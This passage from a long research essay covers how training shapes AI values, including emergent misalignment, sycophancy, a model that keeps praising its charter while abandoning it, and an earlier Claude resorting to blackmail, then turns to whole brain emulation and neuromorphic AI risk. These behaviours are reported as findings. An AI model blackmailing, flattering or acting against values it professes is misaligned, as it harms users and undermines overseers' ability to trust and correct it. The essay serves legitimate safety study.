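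Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly. After one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak in the first 9% of the training. After the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial exercises, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. This is probably because 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although the makers of these collections had not set out to teach political opinions.

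Bhatia and colleagues report that ordinary preference training then changed little, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Most changes were smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data usually differ in style but express much the same opinion. When the team made pairs with opposite opinions, one method raised support for immigration by 0.53, another by 0.15, and a third hardly changed it. The third method penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes, so how much a model's earlier opinions change depends partly on a setting that engineers choose.

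Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety tests, these models behaved very much like the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The team warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

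It isn't obvious from the fine-tuning examples what a model will learn from them, though. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers report that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait. The traits they discuss are expressions of negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail.

Research on flattery also points to the later stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares 29 families of models before and after post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. Models tend to give in when a user states a wrong opinion, but each model gives in more on some questions than on others. This pattern was almost absent before post-training, when its median similarity to the finished model's pattern was 0.03 (1 would be identical). The overall rate of giving in could rise or fall, but typically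 changed by only 0.11. Models might therefore acquire a general readiness to agree in pretraining, then learn in post-training which questions to give in on.

### A few examples against a long education

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that what a model read first shaped what it learned from later practice. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One model read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and another read about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. Both then practised on the same 8,192 examples, in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the two rules led to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

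The team then changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite rule. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

A simple calculation helps to explain how so few examples could outweigh so much reading. Suppose that the reading leaves the odds at 9 to 1 that the model will act as a charter-follower. An example that both kinds of clerk would produce says nothing about which kind to be, so thousands of them leave the odds where they were. Now suppose that a profit-seeker is nine times as likely as a charter-follower to produce a conflicting example. After n of these, the odds are

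9 × (1/9)ⁿ

The odds are even after one conflicting example and 1 to 9 after two. Real networks learn more slowly than this, and some charter-following remained after 164 examples. But the other 8,028 examples carried almost no information about motives, so the 164 were much less outweighed than the counts suggest. Similarly, one unaudited afternoon might reveal more about the bookkeeper's motives than years of honest work under auditors.

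The altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it now gave up the charter more readily the more the charter's crew cost. A questionnaire would not have detected the change. Similarly, patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood can explain why an act is wrong and then do it.

Reading about the charter also only partly taught the models rules that the practice examples never showed. In another version of the experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a very artificial setting, and they accept that AI companies may know better methods. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because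 Anthropic's later training supported its constitution, while the later training in their experiments contradicted the charter.

### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence that late training can strongly affect a model's behavior came by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then sometimes misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving dangerous advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, so the headline figure of 20% overstates how often it happened.

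In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned more from what the code implied about the sort of assistant that would write it than from the code itself.

Training on other narrow tasks has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes very little of the network. It adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow training affects behavior so broadly.

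One plausible answer is that the model already learned the bad character in pretraining, when it learned from internet text to imitate villains as well as nurses. The *Persona Subspace* experiments found a small set of patterns in the network's internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training all used. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never received bad training made it misbehave up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

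If that is right, the last stage of training selected a character the model had already learned in pretraining. Good stories in pretraining don't seem to remove the bad characters a model could take on. Tice and colleagues found that their stories didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

Good behaviour learned in training can generalise in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that late training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including in fields the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted despite attempts to undo them.

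### Whether early training resists later training

When the last stage of training clearly contradicts an earlier one, the model usually follows the last stage. When the last stage teaches nothing relevant, the model falls back on what it learned before. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why an earlier version of Claude resorted to blackmail. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it behaved as an AI in a story would. In one test, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to the name.

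Some behaviour learned in pretraining does last, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which it was hard to remove. How well it survives also depends on the training that follows. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about compassion, then trained it either to write code or to be generally helpful. The version trained on code kept much more of its concern for animals, scoring 32 percentage points higher than the helpful version on questions in English and 26 points higher in other languages. Helpfulness training probably did more damage because it overlaps with moral questions, and a model that learns to give people what they ask for may stop raising objections.

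Earlier training can also change how fast a model learns later, and this can't be seen in its answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with different reward histories needed different amounts of training to be corrected, even when their test scores were the same. The researchers don't yet know whether this happens in large models. If it does, a builder who compared two models by their current behaviour could easily choose the one that was harder to correct.

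### Why a language model is a poor stand-in for a child

Ordered training is a form of the developmental route, but language models belong partly to both routes. Adults who already had values wrote most of their training text. A novel about a theft, for example, usually reflects its author's opinion of thieves. Pretraining is therefore something like making a very rough copy of millions of people from their writing instead of their brains. The copy is too rough to recover any individual, but the model learns how honest people, bullies and saints tend to talk.

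It is hard to learn much about childhood by reordering a model's training text, because the model eventually reads adults' moral conclusions in any order. A child has to reach many of those conclusions herself or hear them from people she knows. Models in the BabyLM competition learn from text that is closer to a child's experience, but the competition mainly tests their language. Researchers could train models only on what young children hear and then test their values, but models trained on so few words might not understand the questions.

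The second difference is that a language model has no inborn social drives. Pretraining rewards it equally for predicting the next word of a threat and the next word of an apology. Unlike the toy learner that finds smiles rewarding, a language model gets no ongoing training in kindness unless its developers add it, so nothing inside the model corrects the effects of a bad round of fine-tuning. A learner with human-like drives might recover from 164 bad examples as soon as it was around people again. But it might also lose good habits that its drives didn't support, as Byrnes expects, so drives wouldn't always protect what it learned early.

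How a model and a person learn may also matter. Fine-tuning can adjust connections throughout the network to fit a few thousand examples. A person who spends a month writing bad code for a dishonest employer can think of it as a job, resent it and go home to her family. Most people in that position don't start praising tyrants. The security-class experiment suggests that a model also responds to the meaning of what it does, but it has no life outside its training to counter the training's effects.

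## Combining the routes, and stopping partway

A real project might well mix copying and training. A team with an imperfect scan would probably train its model to fill the gaps, as the builders of the fly-vision model did. A team raising an artificial learner might want to start from real human drive circuits. The essay *WBE and DRL* proposes a form of imitation learning as a middle way between training a network from scratch and copying nearly every neuron of one person.

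In each mixture, the scan supplies some of the mind's values and the mind has to learn the rest.

| Design | What the scan supplies | What the mind must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of a newborn | One child's innate drives | Nearly everything the child will care about |
| Average of many adults' scans | Perhaps typical human drives | Most of what the donors had learned |
| Scan of the drive circuits alone | Innate drives | Everything else, using an artificial cortex |
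| Adult scan with trained gaps | Many of one person's learned values | Whatever the missing parts contributed |

### Scanning an infant

*Will young ems be created?* (2016), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, considers how children might become emulations. It predicts that people scanned young would adapt better to life as software than people scanned as adults. This would make them more productive and give employers a reason to want them.

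Scanning destroys the brain, so according to the post, nearly every country would probably treat scanning a healthy child as murder. The post discusses two alternatives, late-term aborted fetuses and children whose parents had them frozen after death. As of 2016, Alcor, an organisation that freezes people in the hope of reviving them, had apparently frozen only one person under 21. That family's decision could strongly affect which personalities became common among emulations.

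The post doesn't discuss values. Scanning an infant would spare builders the work of simulating an embryo and let them copy the drives without understanding them. But a newborn has learned very little, so most of what matters for its later values lies in its drives, which a structural scan records worst.

The copy also has to grow up, so its learning rules must stay accurate for about 20 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls these rules the critical uncertainty in emulation. The rules depend on gene activity and protein production, and nobody can follow individual synapses across an intact brain for days to see how they change. An adult copy with slightly wrong learning rules would at least start with the right values.

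Builders also couldn't choose a newborn for its character. They could judge an adult volunteer by their record and by asking former colleagues, but for a newborn they could only look at its relatives. They could raise the same scan many times and keep the version that turned out best, but that would mean discarding the other versions, who would also be people.

Scanning a teenager would be a compromise between copying an adult and growing a new mind. *Will young ems be created?* describes a scenario in which corporations pay a small country to allow scanning, and says the minimum age probably wouldn't go much below 16 at first. A sixteen-year-old would already have learned many values, though in the German panels people's values kept changing until about 40. Employers would presumably choose an age at which people adapt easily, and people's values may not have settled by then.

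### Averaging many adults

In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, a company builds its first human emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of high-functioning volunteers. Many of her settings are averages across their brains. She starts out so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has any beliefs or desires, and the company adjusts her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles a dream or psychosis. It becomes coherent after about a million more.

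Bradley and Saad invented Emma to show how people might mistreat an AI while trying to make it safe, so the millions of years aren't a forecast. But averaging brains probably would produce incoherence, as an example shows. Suppose two people both fear wasps but not dogs. In one brain, cell 1 responds to wasps and cell 2 to dogs. In the other, cell 1 responds to dogs and cell 2 to wasps. In each brain, only the wasp cell excites the fear circuit, with strength 1.

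In the average brain, both cells respond at half strength to both animals, and both excite the fear circuit with a strength of 0.5. A wasp therefore causes a fear of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does a dog. The average brain can't tell the animals apart, even though the two donors agreed completely.

Innate drives might survive averaging better, because the genome puts similar groups of cells in similar places in everyone. Emma would then start out knowing little, more like an infant than an adult. But her donors were adults, so she might also inherit whatever keeps their critical periods closed and lack an infant's ability to learn.

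Emma's values would depend heavily on the adjustments. If engineers kept whichever changes made her think more clearly, she could end up reasoning well but lacking compassion. Emulating a thousand people separately and letting them vote would better capture their typical values, though it would take a thousand times the computing power.

Eth places generic brains somewhere between AI loosely inspired by the brain and an emulation of a particular person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses a forecast of a human emulation by the late 2040s and interprets that emulation as a generic brain with fixed connections, which wouldn't preserve anyone's personality.

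### Copying only the drives

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex as late as possible. If programmers understand the cortex first, they could build powerful learning systems without knowing how to make them compassionate.

Byrnes thinks wiring maps would help much more with drives than with learning. A map of an adult's cortex mostly shows what that person has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of how they learned it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits, each with its own job, so knowing their wiring helps a lot. Researchers rarely study these circuits closely unless they are relevant to a disease, as hunger circuits are to obesity.

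In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes says this part of the brain has a few thousand groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would help researchers choose which groups to study first, but they would still need theory and experiments to find the ones behind compassion.

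The hypothalamus and brainstem make up roughly 3% of the brain's volume. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a whole brain would cost around $4 billion, using an optimised microscope that nobody has built yet. If the cost is proportional to volume, scanning these regions would cost about $120 million, which a government or a rich donor could afford.

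Byrnes wants to understand the drives and write them into an AI. Someone could instead run a copy of the circuits and attach an artificial cortex. That would require less understanding, but the circuits evolved to receive signals from human eyes, skin and guts. An inborn face detector would be useless if a robot's camera supplied pictures in the wrong form. The artificial cortex might also lack a good equivalent of the prefrontal region that the two patients with early brain damage had lost.

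### Why partial likeness might be dangerous

Bostrom uses the term "neuromorphic AI" for machines that use some of the brain's methods but aren't biologically realistic. He argued in The Conversation that such a machine could succeed even if its makers didn't fully understand it, much as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred a mathematical approach that would force programmers to understand what they were building. He also expected attempts at emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude emulation.

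A machine that copied how people learn but not what motivates them could become very good at predicting what pleases or frightens people, but it would have no reason of its own to prefer pleasing them.

Eth's J-shaped curve combines two effects. The more a design resembles a brain, the messier it is, which makes it harder for its builders to give it the values they want. But a design that very closely resembles a brain inherits human values without anyone having to specify them. Eth therefore expects a full emulation to be the safest, a wholly new design to be less safe, and a partly brain-like machine to be the most dangerous.

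The curve is a conjecture, with no measurements behind it. Eth gives no equation either, but an invented one shows what the shape depends on:

S = 1 − x + 1.5xⁿ

Here S is safety and x is likeness to a human brain, from 0 to 1. The term −x is the safety lost to messiness, and 1.5xⁿ is the safety gained from inherited values. A new design scores 1 and a perfect emulation scores 1.5, whatever n is. If n = 4, most of the gain comes as x nears 1, and a machine at x = 0.5 scores 0.59, which is worse than either. If n = 1, the gain grows steadily, the same machine scores 1.25, and the curve has no dip.

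The argument therefore depends on human values appearing late in the process. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he thought a copy might need to be more faithful to inherit human values than to do useful work. A company could then stop once it had a copy it could sell, before that copy reproduced anyone's values well.

But a single measure of likeness doesn't show which parts of a machine are brain-like. A machine with human drives and an artificial cortex might be about as brain-like as one with a human cortex and artificial drives, and the two would then get the same score on Eth's curve. Byrnes hopes for the first machine and fears the second.

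### Partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses a similar idea to argue against trying to emulate people at all. Its author thinks a true emulation would be very helpful, but expects researchers to produce many partial emulations first. The post defines a partial emulation as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, which could include even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron.

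Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will master them at different times. AI developers could use the easier parts and train a network to replace the rest. A replacement that works is easier to find than one that works as a human brain does, so the author argues that the result would be more capable but less human. It might behave like a person for half a minute, then drift away from human behavior as its artificial learning rules took over. The author thinks that solving from 5% to 95% of the problem would be "quite bad", and that most projects that made much progress would end up in that range.

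One commenter would start by emulating flies, mice and small primates, and doubts that an emulated mouse could ever become dangerous. The author replies that someone could take the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it with ordinary machine learning. Nobody knows whether that would work, but if it did, the result would learn the way a mouse does and have whatever goals its trainers gave it.

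Some unfinished emulations would keep a person's values, though. A copy of a whole adult brain without plasticity might be accurate for a few minutes, and in that time it should care about the same things as the original, although it couldn't do much. A human-like cortex without human drives could keep learning for years and never care about anybody. The author's warning applies much better to the cortex than to the short-lived copy.

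Another commenter suggests giving many short-lived copies of trusted people small pieces of a larger job. The author doubts that copies lasting 30 seconds could tell good work from bad, finds the plan more plausible with copies that last five or ten hours, and thinks a month would probably be enough. But an emulation that stayed accurate for months would need nearly everything a permanent one needs. The author also expects a copy's errors to be systematic. For example, it might fail to form new concepts or feel no dread about something the original person would dread.

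Cost gives owners another reason to settle for an imitation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one emulation in real time would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, a powerful type of AI processor, and cost about $40,000 an hour. Its owners could instead train a smaller network to imitate it. According to the post, this might work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain to work for how their beliefs and memories would change over months. The smaller network might therefore repeat the original's opinions without revising them as the original would.

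### Whether emulation should come first

Eth wants emulations to arrive before AI of a completely new design. People could upload someone intelligent and ethical, who could then help make later AI safe. Fast emulations could also give an AI much more feedback about human values than ordinary people can. An early emulation that turned out badly would be easier to stop, because it would be no smarter than a human.

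Bostrom objects that a new design will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so building emulations first would mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Superintelligence 27* adds that the second transition might be less sudden, since fast emulations would already be around to deal with it, but leaves the overall effect unclear.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to a new design carries a 20% risk of disaster. Emulations carry a 5% risk, and with their help the later step to a new design carries 12%. The total risk with emulations first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12, or about 16%, so Eth is right on these numbers. But suppose an emulation project might accidentally produce neuromorphic AI, which carries a 30% risk. The project is then riskier than going straight to a new design if the chance of that accident is above about 26%. Eth accepts the general point,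 and supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

Mapping the drives first would reduce the risk of such an accident, because researchers would understand human motives before they could build human-like learning. But Byrnes thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the cortex and other learning regions. Someone would therefore need to fund work on the drives for it to come first.

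### After language models

By late 2026 companies had built very capable AI without copying a brain or raising a child machine, which greatly weakens the argument for getting emulations first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that human emulation will take decades without AI that can do most of the work. Even with such AI, it predicts at least six months and more realistically over a year, because neurons and brain tissue take months to grow and prepare. The first emulations might also run at no more than about five times human speed. A few slow, expensive emulations would be limited help in making AI safe, especially if they arrived after the AI did.

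The warning about partial emulations is weaker too. A commenter under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that AI companies keep improving their systems anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

Both arguments would be stronger if governments agreed to a long pause in AI development, which might give emulations time to arrive and be useful. But the warning's author replies that emulation research would also become a way around the pause, since it could uncover powerful new learning methods. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives only about a 1% chance, as a rough guess, that such a pause happens and emulations are useful.

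Language models also complicate Eth's curve. Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI with a design that its makers understood deeply, but developers trained language models without understanding in detail how they would work. The models' structure isn't much like a brain's, yet they have learned a lot about human values from text. Even if neuromorphic AI is as risky as Bostrom thought, it may be no riskier than the language models companies have built.

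Byrnes's case for mapping the drives holds up better, because researchers could use the map without ever finishing an emulation. But the map would be most useful for building a brain-like learner. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, but that now looks doubtful. If companies keep building on language models, there may be no obvious place in those systems to put a human drive.

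AI may help emulation more than emulation helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping and simulating brains. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation researcher recalls entering the field mainly to reduce the risks of AI. He or she hoped that AI models based on human brains would share human values, but is now less sure of this. If emulations do come later, their builders will have less reason to rush out a partial copy and could wait for one that keeps the original person's values.
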